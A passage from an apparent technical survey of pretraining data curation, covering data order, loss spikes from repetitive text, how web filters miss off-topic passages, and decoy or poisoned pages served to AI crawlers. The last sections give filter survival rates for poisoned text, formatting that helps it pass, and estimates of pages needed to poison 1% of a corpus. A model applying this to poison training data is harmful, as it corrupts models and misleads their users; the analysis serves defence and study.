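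*MindLLM* (2023) compared training on separate blocks of Chinese and English text with training on a shuffled mixture. When the test prompts contained five worked examples, the model trained on blocks scored higher at first, but its score on the English test MMLU began to fall after about 22,000 steps, and its score on the Chinese test C-Eval fell sharply after about 17,000. The shuffled model's loss on both languages decreased steadily. Without worked examples, the two models scored about the same.

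Shuffling is not always best. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) trained Pythia models repeatedly on 100 documents and measured the loss on each document just before training on it again. A fixed order gave a lower average loss than a new random order on each pass. This setting is unusual because the model can learn the repeated order, which is not possible in a single pass over the web.

When developers train a finished model on a large block of new text, they usually try to limit forgetting with replay, which mixes some of the old text with the new. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that raising the learning rate again, as developers often do at this stage, increases both learning and forgetting, and tested replay as a way to limit the forgetting. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that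 models forgot what they learned in a later training stage less easily if some of that stage's data had already appeared in pretraining.

### Repeated sequences and sudden rises in loss

A loss spike is a sudden rise in training loss in an otherwise smooth run. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, distinguishes two kinds. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, but wide ones can lower test scores to nearly the level of random guessing.

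Text that repeats the same few tokens appears to be one trigger of training instability. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on roughly 4 to 7 trillion tokens. An earlier model in the series had frequent spikes during training. The team found that many of the batches in which spikes occurred contained long runs of repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens).

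The team therefore removed every document in which a string of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row. As a safeguard, the training program also ignored the loss on any remaining sequences of this kind. In a comparison of two runs, this safeguard eliminated many, but not all, spikes in the size of the gradient. It did not stop the gradient from growing slowly over the run, which the team also considered a warning sign.

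The link between repetition and spikes is only a tendency. Walsh and colleagues found that a sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one, or with the data in one order but not after reshuffling. Sequences associated with a spike also appeared in other batches without causing one.

Repetition plausibly has this effect because repeated contexts all push the parameters in the same direction. The average of 4,096 gradients of length 1 has a length of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, if they point in unrelated directions, but a length of 1 if they are identical. The effect should be greatest early in training, because a model soon learns to predict repetition, and the loss and gradients are then small.

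*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 12-billion-parameter model, fits this account. The model's developers traced two spikes at the very start of training to sequences with very few different tokens, some of which were a single token repeated throughout. In response, they removed samples with fewer than 82 different tokens, about 1% of the 8,192-token sequence length.

Other repetitive documents later caused dips in the loss instead. The developers had sorted the training sequences by a code computed from their tokens, so identical sequences ended up side by side. Each training phase consisted of 16 parts sorted this way, and the loss dipped 16 times per phase. The dips had no measurable effect on training. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) examines a separate problem, copies of whole documents scattered through a corpus.

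### Is the text the cause or only the trigger?

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, argue that removing the text treats a symptom rather than the cause of loss spikes. They caused spikes in a 162-million-parameter model by using a high learning rate. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well overall. Skipping batches with an unusually high loss and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spike.

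The highest loss found during one spike was 610, in ordinary prose about a war commemoration. The next token should have completed the word "Commandery". Replacing the token before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. This sensitivity suggests that the model had become unstable and that many different texts could have exposed the problem.

Changing the model's design worked better than skipping data. Chen and colleagues added adjustable scaling factors to the model's normalisation layers, which keep internal values within a moderate range, and the fast spikes disappeared in all five pairs of runs. Walsh and colleagues saw no difference when they made a similar change, but a new way of setting the initial parameters helped greatly. In a test designed to provoke spikes, it cut the share of extreme gradient values (those at least seven standard deviations from the recent average) from 0.40%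 to 0.03%.

These findings don't rule out a benefit from filtering. The OLMo 2 team removed a recognisable kind of text before training, while Chen and colleagues skipped whatever had just produced a high loss. Still, a stable model should need such filters less. Fewer gradient spikes may not mean fewer loss spikes. In the earlier OLMo model, large gradient spikes often came before loss spikes, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) found that the gradient gave little warning of loss spikes in a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters.

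Technical text can also accompany loss spikes without doing lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes continued pretraining of 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models on a mixture of ordinary text and biological sequences and structures. Its developers suspect the varied mixture caused the spikes. The loss recovered within a few steps, and held-out loss was about the same before and after each spike. However, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes from which a chemistry model did not recover by itself, and its developers could not trace them to any particular data.

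### Tables and logs

Among reference texts, tables and logs are the most likely to contain the repetition that worried the OLMo 2 team. A rainfall table for a dry month can easily contain 32 zeros in a row, while a writer almost never repeats a phrase that many times. A log that records "no signal" every second has the same pattern, unless a new timestamp on each line breaks up the repetition.

Filters against spikes can therefore remove useful reference text. Under the OLMo 2 rule, one long run of empty cells is enough to discard a whole report, including its prose. The Mellum 2 rule could remove even tables that contain no exact repetition. If a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, a long table of measurements may contain only the ten digits, a decimal point and a few separators, which is far fewer than the required 82 different tokens. For code files, Walsh and colleagues added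 a rule aimed at binary and mostly numerical content, which discards a document if a single word makes up more than 30% of it.

Ignoring the loss only on the repeated stretch would be less drastic, since the model could still learn from the rest of the document. An engineering manual written in continuous prose should pass all of these rules, even if it has nothing to do with the page around it.

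## How filters find off-topic text, and what they miss

Most filters give a whole page one score for its language, repetition or style. They catch gibberish and many tables, but hardly any of them check whether a passage fits the page around it. A long, well-written passage on an unrelated subject therefore tends to pass, and it can even raise the page's score. Three invented pages show how this works in DCLM, the open pipeline that produced DCLM-Baseline:

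- a page of 3,000 made-up words, each with three to eight random letters
- a parts table of 2,000 bolts, with rows like "4417-022 hex bolt M8 40 zinc 0.18"
- a cooking page of 1,000 words, with a fluent 3,000-word passage on metallurgy in the middle

### Language, repetition and common words

DCLM starts with a set of rules modelled on RefinedWeb. Mohri and colleagues applied three of these rules to their raw sample one at a time, then all the rules together, then the full pipeline. The table gives the share of tokens left each time and the likely result for the three pages:

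| Filter | Tokens left | Random letters | Parts table | Cooking page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 28.2% | Probably fails | Uncertain | Passes |
| Repetition only | 45.3% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stop words only | 50.4% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Full pipeline | 2.1% | Fails | Fails | Depends on its quality score |

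The English rule uses fastText, a simple classifier that averages learned vectors for a text's words and word fragments and converts the average into a probability for each language. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) describe a typical cut-off that keeps pages with an English probability above 0.65. Random letters should score low. The parts table could score above or below the cut-off, because it mixes English words such as "hex bolt" with part numbers, which belong to no language.

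The repetition rules come from Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, lists the limits that the open dataset Dolma uses. A page fails if its most common two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of its characters, or if repeated ten-word sequences make up more than 10%. In the parts table, "hex bolt" takes up 8 of the 34 characters in each row, or 24%, so the table fails. A table of many different parts could pass, because its rows have seven words and so every ten-word sequence contains a part number that appears nowhere else.

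The stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" or "with". The parts table has none, so it fails. A page of 3,000 random words contains 0.06 of them on average and has about a 0.2% chance of containing at least two, so it almost always fails too. The cooking page passes because it has hundreds, most of them in the metallurgy passage.

These rules often reject the same pages. If the three in the table rejected pages independently, they would together leave 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or 6.4%, of the tokens, but the full set of RefinedWeb rules, which includes these three and several more, leaves 13%. The repetition rule was a poor filter by itself. At every level of compute Mohri and colleagues tested, at least two of the other datasets gave a lower loss.

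Developers who want technical text can loosen the rules. Dolma rejects a page if fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter, and only 57% of the words in the parts table do. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens whose quality rules reject a page for this reason only if fewer than 40% of its words contain a letter. The rules skip this test for pages that look like mathematics or code, and they allow repeated ten-word sequences in up to half of a page. They removed 32% of the documents that had passed the dataset's language filter.

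### Deduplication

Deduplication removes the metallurgy passage only if the same passage appears elsewhere. DCLM uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of the word sequences already processed, and can delete a repeated paragraph without discarding the page. If a thousand cooking sites carried the same passage, this method should remove nearly all the copies.

Many other pipelines compare whole documents, which works less well here. Suppose two cooking pages share the 3,000-word passage but have different recipes of 1,000 words each. The usual similarity measure divides the text they share by all the distinct text in the two pages, which gives 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.6. Common cut-offs are between 0.7 and 0.8, so these pipelines would keep both pages. *LP Data Pipeline* (2024) also deduplicates each Common Crawl release separately, so even an exact copy can survive if it appears in a different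 release.

### A quality classifier trained on explanations

DCLM's last step is a second fastText classifier. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, the classifier's examples of good text come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular answers on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", rather than from encyclopedia articles or books. Its negative examples are random web pages. Deduplication and this classifier together keep about a sixth of the tokens that pass the RefinedWeb rules.

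A passage explaining why fast cooling hardens steel reads much like an answer on that forum, so it could raise the cooking page's score. FastText averages its vectors over the whole page, which means that the page's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are roughly the average of the log-odds of its parts, weighted by length. Suppose the recipe alone has log-odds of −5, a score of 0.007, and the passage alone has −2, a score of 0.12. The whole page then has

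(1,000 × −5 + 3,000 × −2) / 4,000 = −2.75

which is a score of 0.06. *FLUX* uses a cut-off of about 0.025 for this classifier. With these invented scores, the recipe would fail by itself and pass because of the metallurgy.

Other quality classifiers may miss the passage entirely. The FineWeb-Edu classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, or about 380 words. If the page opens with 500 words of recipe and the software keeps only the first 512 tokens, the score depends on the recipe alone.

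Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much a page's style affects the scores classifiers give it. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information, then scored both versions with three classifiers. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose slightly more. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of pages failed at the common cut-off of 3 before the rewrite and passed after it.

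Scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier also varied by subject, with science pages among the highest across 26 subject areas. Rewriting may sometimes make a page clearer, so not every changed decision is an error. But on 100 pages, human raters' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those from the kind of language model that supplies the classifier's training labels. The pages were chosen because rewriting changed their scores most, so the gap is probably smaller on typical pages.

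### Perplexity

A perplexity filter scores each page by its perplexity under a small language model. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, describe a common version, in which a model with 137 million parameters scores every page and the filter discards those farthest from the median. Four invented tokens from each kind of text show what this does:

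| Text | Probabilities of four tokens | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Metallurgy | 0.05, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.1 |
| Random letters | 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0001, 0.0004 | 3,976 |
| Table of part codes | 0.001, 0.002, 0.001, 0.01 | 473 |
| Table of repeated entries | 0.9, 0.98, 0.98, 0.9 | 1.06 |

The random letters have a perplexity far from the median, so the filter removes them. It can also remove useful tables, because perplexity measures how predictable text is, which has little to do with whether it is useful. A table full of codes is hard to predict, while one with repeated entries is unusually easy. A table that mixes codes and repeated entries could have a perplexity near the median and pass.

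The metallurgy passage is about as predictable as the recipe. Only the two changes of subject are unusual, and averaging the loss over the whole cooking page hides them. Even if each change added 10 to the loss on one token, which is about the most that Yuan and colleagues measured after generated text, the average over the page's roughly 5,300 tokens would rise by only 20 / 5,300, or about 0.004.

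Perplexity filtering also takes a lot of computation. Seo and colleagues report that it took 216 GPU hours on a corpus of 6 billion tokens. At that rate, filtering a 240-trillion-token crawl would take 8.6 million GPU hours. Their alternative took a quarter of an hour on the same corpus because it relies only on how common each token is in the corpus. For each page, it computes the average of the logarithms of these frequencies and the standard deviation of the frequencies themselves, and it discards pages on which either number is unusual.

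This works because ordinary prose mixes very common words, such as "the" and "of", with rarer ones in fairly stable proportions. A list of nouns without sentences has an unusual spread of word frequencies, so the parts table would probably fail, while the metallurgy passage has a normal mix and would pass. Models trained on text filtered this way scored higher on average across 20 benchmarks than models trained on perplexity-filtered text.

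The method that needs less computation can flag text just because it is rare in the corpus. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text amounting to 1% of an English corpus, the filter flagged nearly all of it, but it flagged a smaller proportion as the share of Chinese grew. It could also flag a small collection of pages in chemical notation because such pages are rare.

### Topic and format classifiers

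A topic classifier assigns a page to a subject such as food or science, and a format classifier assigns it to a type such as tutorial, product page or forum thread. Developers can use these labels to set how much of each kind of text to keep. In the Dolma 3 pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested, each topic has its own quality cut-off, so science pages don't crowd out other subjects just because they score higher.

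But a single label for a whole page cannot show that part of the page is off topic. Three quarters of the cooking page is about metallurgy, so a classifier that uses the whole text would probably label it science or engineering, and the metallurgy would then seem to belong there. Removing every page on metallurgy would remove the passage, but also the pages from which a model could best learn the subject.

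Some classifiers are trained to find text that resembles benchmark questions rather than text of generally high quality. *FLUX* adds one that recognises pages similar to at least one benchmark example, and keeps any page that passes either this classifier or DCLM's. From one Common Crawl release, the combination kept 50 billion tokens, compared with 40 billion for DCLM. Such a classifier could keep the cooking page only because its metallurgy resembles a science question.

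### Filtering parts of a page

Finding an off-topic passage requires a method that examines parts of a page. Main-content extraction is the first step that does this, but it keeps long prose regardless of subject. It often keeps short off-topic text too. Graf and colleagues simulated replacing readers' comments with unrelated questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and extraction kept 71.9% of them.

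The later filters had much the same effect on the altered pages as on pages with their original comments. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the altered pages, language rules kept 40.4% of those, and quality rules kept 47.1% of what was left. In total, 5.5% of the altered pages passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

Line filters can delete on-topic text from the cooking page and keep the off-topic text. One rule in Dolma deletes every line that does not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. This would remove "200 g flour" and the other ingredients but keep the metallurgy. It would also remove the whole parts table, because every row ends in a price. If a page loses more than half its lines this way, Dolma discards the page.

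Token-level filtering keeps the whole page as context but trains the model on only some of its tokens. One approach compares the loss of the model in training with that of a reference model trained on good text:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

If both models have a loss of 2.3 on a random digit, the excess is zero and training skips the digit. If their losses on a word in the metallurgy passage are 4.0 and 2.5, the excess is 1.5, so training keeps the word as one the model can still learn. This approach removes noise, but it may favour well-written off-topic text. Simpler rules can discard useful tokens, as happened in the loss-spike experiments when training skipped the tokens with the highest loss.

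Topic-shift detection comes closest to testing for off-topic passages directly. It splits a page into passages, represents each one as a vector, and measures the cosine between neighbours. With only two dimensions, one for cooking and one for metals, the cooking page might look like this:

| Passage | Vector (cooking, metals) | Cosine with the previous passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe, first part | (0.9, 0.1) | – |
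| Recipe, second part | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.99 |
| Metallurgy, first part | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.35 |
| Metallurgy, second part | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.99 |
| Recipe, last part | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.35 |

Cosine similarity drops at both edges of an off-topic passage, and the text then returns to its original subject. A page that moves from one topic to another would show only one drop. But a useful digression on why cast-iron pans hold heat could also produce two drops, as could a news page with several stories.

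False alarms are a serious problem because insertions are probably rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an off-topic passage, and a detector finds 90% of those pages but wrongly flags 2% of normal ones. Among a million pages, it would flag 900 correctly and 19,980 wrongly, so only about 4% of the flagged pages would contain an off-topic passage. The detector would also have to compute a vector for every passage in the crawl. The public descriptions of DCLM, Dolma and FineWeb do not include this step.

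### Better benchmark scores without better prediction of good text

Developers usually defend quality classifiers by pointing to higher benchmark scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that these gains do not mean the selected text resembles the good text the classifier was trained to recognise. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several reference sets, each a collection of text chosen as an example of high quality. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than a model trained without the filter.

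The reason lies in what the classifier computes. A perfect classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

where p_good and p_web are the page's probabilities under the reference set and the web. Ranking pages by this score is the same as ranking them by p_good / p_web, so a page scores highest if it is common in the reference set and rare on the web. An invented example shows the effect:

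| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary articles | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Textbook-style answers | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Spam and menus | 0% | 48% | 0 |

A filter that keeps the top 2% of the web selects only textbook-style answers, even though most of the reference set is ordinary articles. A model trained on that text gets better at answering questions and worse at predicting articles. Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in one real reference set. As they made the filter stricter, the model's loss fell on the tenth of the set that the classifier scored highest and rose sharply on the tenth it scored lowest.

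They also tried a method that samples web text to match the reference set as a whole. When the reference set was a general collection of instructions and answers, the method lowered the loss on that collection but gave lower benchmark scores than the classifier. In another test, they treated the top 20% of web text as a large reference set and trained a new classifier to recognise it. A model trained on the new classifier's top 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the reference set itself. However, this reference set was already filtered web text, so the result does not show that classifiers can improve on carefully edited sources.

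Some of the benchmark gains may come from selecting text that resembles the tests. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed test questions into a collection of documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier consistently put the questions near the top. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, a leaked question in that 5% becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. The paper's own classifier did not noticeably favour the questions, so the problem is avoidable.

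Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using classifiers to remove bad text rather than to select a tiny amount of the best. Results for Arabic in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) support this advice. Keeping 56% of the pages worked better than keeping 10% or 20% with either of the two classifiers used to rank them.

### How to judge a filter

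A sound evaluation starts with people labelling samples of both the text a filter keeps and the text it removes. Even a small error rate in the removed text can mean losing a lot of useful text, because filters can remove so much. The RefinedWeb rules remove 87% of the tokens in the raw sample. If 10% of those tokens were useful, the rules would discard useful text equal to 8.7% of the sample, two thirds as much as everything they keep. Evaluators could estimate a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points by labelling 400 random removed passages.

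Labels cannot show whether a filter's mistakes matter to a model, so a developer should next train small models with and without the filter. Both should train on the same number of tokens, with several runs each to measure chance variation. The developer should then measure benchmark scores and the loss on several kinds of text, including tables and specialist prose, because benchmark scores alone could make a filter that favours exam-style writing look better than it is.

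Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A has a lower loss on B than a model trained on B does. When they damaged text by shuffling the words in some documents, the less damaged text usually passed this test. Text that a quality classifier ranked higher did not pass consistently, which suggests that the classifier was measuring style or subject more than quality.

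The last step is to repeat the comparison with a second model size. The best filter depended on model size in the raw-text experiment, although results in the shuffled-word experiment changed little between models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

If off-topic passages appear in 1% of pages and raise the loss by about 0.001, as the packing results suggest, chance differences between training runs could easily hide the improvement from removing them, even in a careful test. To make the effect easier to detect, a developer could insert such passages into 20% of the pages and compare models trained on the altered pages before and after filtering.

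## Decoy pages served to AI crawlers

Some website owners deliberately serve irrelevant, meaningless or faulty text to AI crawlers. The tools they use can waste a crawler's time and help identify it, but nobody appears to have tested whether training on the text damages a model. Very little of this text has turned up in public training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched 443 million documents in the FineWeb dataset for pages from one well-known crawler trap and found a single page.

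### True facts, word salad and faulty code

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up other people's websites, launched AI Labyrinth in March 2025. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores requests to stay away, hidden links on the site lead the crawler to pages that a language model wrote in advance. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), these pages contain real scientific facts, because the company did not want to spread misinformation, but the facts are unrelated to the site. For example, a bakery's website might give the crawler an article on plate tectonics.

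Cloudflare says it serves decoy pages to waste crawlers' resources and to identify bots. It argues that blocking a bot alerts the operator, who then changes tactics, while a believable decoy doesn't alert them. People are very unlikely to follow four links into the decoy pages, so Cloudflare treats any visitor that does as a probable bot.

Nepenthes and Iocaine, both released in January 2025, serve crawlers nonsense, which they can generate with a Markov chain. This program counts which words follow each other in a source text and picks each new word according to those counts. In the source text "the pump feeds the tank and the pump stops", "pump" follows "the" twice and "tank" follows it once, so the program picks "pump" after "the" with a probability of 2/3. It might produce "the tank and the pump feeds the pump stops", which is meaningless even though every pair of neighbouring words appears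 in the source.

Each Nepenthes page loads slowly on purpose and contains about a dozen links to more pages of the same kind. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Nepenthes' pseudonymous maker, Aaron B, says a site can use it defensively, because a flood of fake addresses makes a crawler less likely to find the real pages. Aaron B also describes using it to attack AI companies by wasting their computing power and filling their disks.

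Iocaine stands in front of a website and decides whether each visitor gets the real page or garbage. According to its documentation, it aims to reduce the load from crawlers, keep them in a maze of garbage pages and identify them. Its maker, Gergely Nagy, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that every fake link contains a string that appears nowhere outside the maze. Any visitor who requests such a link must therefore have got it from the maze, even if the request comes from a real browser at a new IP address.

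Poison Fountain, which attracted public attention in January 2026, is the only one of the four whose main aim is to harm models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Site owners forward crawlers' requests to the service, which generates a new document for each request. Most of the output looks like source code or technical documentation but contains logical or factual errors.

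### Site owners' reasons, and the objections

Many site owners complain about crawler traffic. 404 Media reports that Anthropic's crawler hit the repair site iFixit more than a million times in one day. The Linux news site LWN has over 750,000 items, and several crawlers can overwhelm it by each downloading all of them repeatedly.

A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but not all comply. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) cites controlled tests by Kim and colleagues in which compliance depended on both the bot and the instruction. Refusing requests can also backfire. Nagy found that when he at first answered crawlers with error messages, some came back in disguise and in greater numbers. Those that received garbage behaved somewhat better. This is one operator's experience, but it agrees with Cloudflare's reason for not just blocking bots.

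The main practical objection is that a trap also burdens its owner. The heise online article *Nepenthes* warns that trapped crawlers keep the owner's server busy, and that a site using Nepenthes will probably disappear from Google's results because the trap also catches search engine crawlers. Cloudflare tries to avoid this by hiding its links from verified crawlers and marking the decoy pages as not for indexing. Herman, a blogger who built a similar text generator, advises most owners to keep refusing requests with an error code.

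Critics also doubt that the traps hold crawlers for long, since modern crawlers limit how many pages they take from one site. Silvers (2026) tested this in *Feeding the Crawlers* with a website for an invented company. The site had a valid robots.txt file and did nothing to slow or block crawlers. It served a billion requests in five months, for 969 million different URLs. OpenAI's GPTBot made 151 million of the requests and Anthropic's ClaudeBot made 63 million. If these crawlers have a limit per site, it must be very high or easy to get around. Silvers suspects that many bots treat each subdomain as a separate website.

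TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that poisoning carries a huge risk of collateral damage. If poisoning worked, the wrong answers would mostly reach users who had no say in how the company collected its data.

### How much reached Common Crawl

Zhang and colleagues started with 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026, and identified 3,312 about concrete actions against AI. Only 151 of those concerned data poisoning. Tools that alter images to protect artists' work came up far more often. Users disagreed about whether decoy text works. In 11 threads with testable claims, users asserted that it passes training-data filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

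To find out what crawlers store, the team looked up eight public addresses that Reddit users had named as sources of decoy text. They checked the six Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026 and downloaded every archived page to confirm what it contained:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own Markov trap | 179 | 55 |
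| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The archive also held 4,353 distinct documents from two sites that the Reddit posts had not mentioned, both run by Iocaine's maker. This brings the total to 4,917 documents in half a year, while the November 2026 release alone contains 2.20 billion pages. The real number of decoys must be higher, because the team could check only the addresses it knew about.

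All the captured pages came from sites run by the tools' makers. The only independent copy of Poison Fountain on the list does not appear in Common Crawl. Companies that run commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch or keep, so their collections could contain far more decoy text than Common Crawl does.

The study did not include AI Labyrinth. If Cloudflare's safeguards steer verified crawlers away from its decoy pages as described, few of those pages are likely to reach Common Crawl.

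### What the filters kept

The team then ran decoy text through reproductions of three public filtering pipelines: those of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline. It collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, of which 968 were text and 1,003 were code. It also generated 2,000 pages with its own copy of Iocaine and 4,000 with Nepenthes' text generator. The table gives the share of documents that each pipeline kept:

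| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain, text only | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes maze, pages from Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

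Most of the random pages are not in English, so comparing the Nepenthes pages with all of them is misleading. Of the random pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb's rules kept 33.2%, compared with 3.0% to 6.7% of the Nepenthes pages. The filters therefore remove most Markov text, although they were not designed to recognise it.

Iocaine's low scores may not apply to every site that uses it. The team's copy produced titles, metadata and links but no article, whereas Nagy's demonstration site also serves paragraphs of Markov text.

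Small changes to a page's format greatly changed how many pages passed FineWeb's rules. Of the archived pages from the blogger's trap, 69.1% passed. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt that page format with their own Markov text, and 91.9% of their pages passed. Without the punctuation at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% did, although the text was just as meaningless. DCLM-Baseline's pipeline rejected every page in both of their versions, so a format that gets through one pipeline can fail another.

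FineWeb covers crawls up to June 2025, but the team searched only its documents from two of them. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze in those two crawls. At a survival rate of 3.0%, about one of these pages should have passed the filters, and one did. Part of that page reads "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter scored the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Poison Fountain appeared too late to be in this version of FineWeb.

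### Faulty technical text passes like clean technical text

Three researchers checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand and found at least one error in 68.0% of them. One news story mentioned the "Fort Worth Astros", a baseball team that does not exist. One piece of code was valid but had two branches swapped, so it discarded a value it should have saved.

The StarCoder2 pipeline, which filters source code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. The share of checked files that contained an error barely changed, from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after. This pipeline works on public code repositories, so faulty code would reach it only if someone uploaded it there. A tool called Slopinator already automates such uploads.

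The filters were no better at finding errors in prose, although the results look different. A single rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed. Real documentation fails the same rule because it contains so many symbols and numbers. FineWeb's rules kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written as documentation and 0.3% of the real documentation, while C4's kept about half of each. Used alone, DCLM-Baseline's quality classifier accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 11.2% of real English web pages.

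Language models did not reliably find the errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human checkers agreed with each other at 0.92, but the best model agreed with them at 0.57. The six did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better. A simpler precaution is to block known addresses, since Reddit users had publicly named all three sources in the capture table.

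### How many pages would make up 1% of a corpus?

Suppose someone wants decoys to make up a share f of a finished corpus of T tokens. If each page has t tokens and a fraction s of the pages survives filtering, crawlers have to collect

f T / (t s)

pages. For 1% of 15 trillion tokens, the decoys have to supply 150 billion tokens. With pages of 1,000 tokens and no filtering, that takes 150 million pages. At the 3% survival rate of the archived maze pages, it takes 5 billion.

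| Share that survives | Where the rate comes from | Pages that crawlers have to collect | Size relative to the November 2026 Common Crawl release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | No filtering | 150 million | 0.07 |
| 91.9% | Rebuilt trap, FineWeb rules | 163 million | 0.07 |
| 13.0% | Poison Fountain text, FineWeb rules | 1.15 billion | 0.5 |
| 3.0% | Archived Nepenthes pages, FineWeb rules | 5 billion | 2.3 |
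| 0.1% | Poison Fountain text, DCLM-Baseline rules | 150 billion | 68 |

This calculation assumes that every page is different, that the developer uses each one once, and that survival rates stay the same however many decoys there are. The last assumption probably favours the decoys, because a developer who noticed millions of similar pages could write a rule to filter them out. The assumed page length also favours the decoys, because a typical Nepenthes page has fewer than 700 characters after extraction, or about 170 tokens at four characters per token. With pages that short, the figure of 5 billion rises to about 29 billion.

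If Common Crawl captured other mazes at the rate it captured the Nepenthes maze, about 10 million of them would have to run for six months to supply 5 billion pages. Commercial crawlers seem to request far more pages. GPTBot's 151 million requests to Silvers's site would be just enough to fill 1% of the corpus if each had returned a page of 1,000 tokens and OpenAI had kept every page. OpenAI is unlikely to have kept them all, because the site assembles its pages from lists of ready-made content. Deduplication could remove many of them, and OpenAI could exclude the whole site with one rule.

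Even if decoys displaced 1% of the useful text, the displacement alone would not noticeably harm the model. At 15 trillion tokens, the two versions of the scaling formula predict that it would raise the loss by 0.0001 to 0.0002.

### Measured effects on crawlers

Zhang and colleagues measured the burden Iocaine puts on crawlers by comparing a local copy of it with an ordinary site that had the same page size and number of links per page. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine's maze, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses, so a crawler without a limit of its own would never finish. The team stopped theirs at 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses still waiting.

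Live sites also attract a lot of wasted requests. During the podcast interview, Nagy's server was handling about 260 requests a second, 99% of them from bots caught in the maze. Iocaine was using about a quarter of one processor core. No one has published what such requests cost AI companies, and the amount may be trivial for them.

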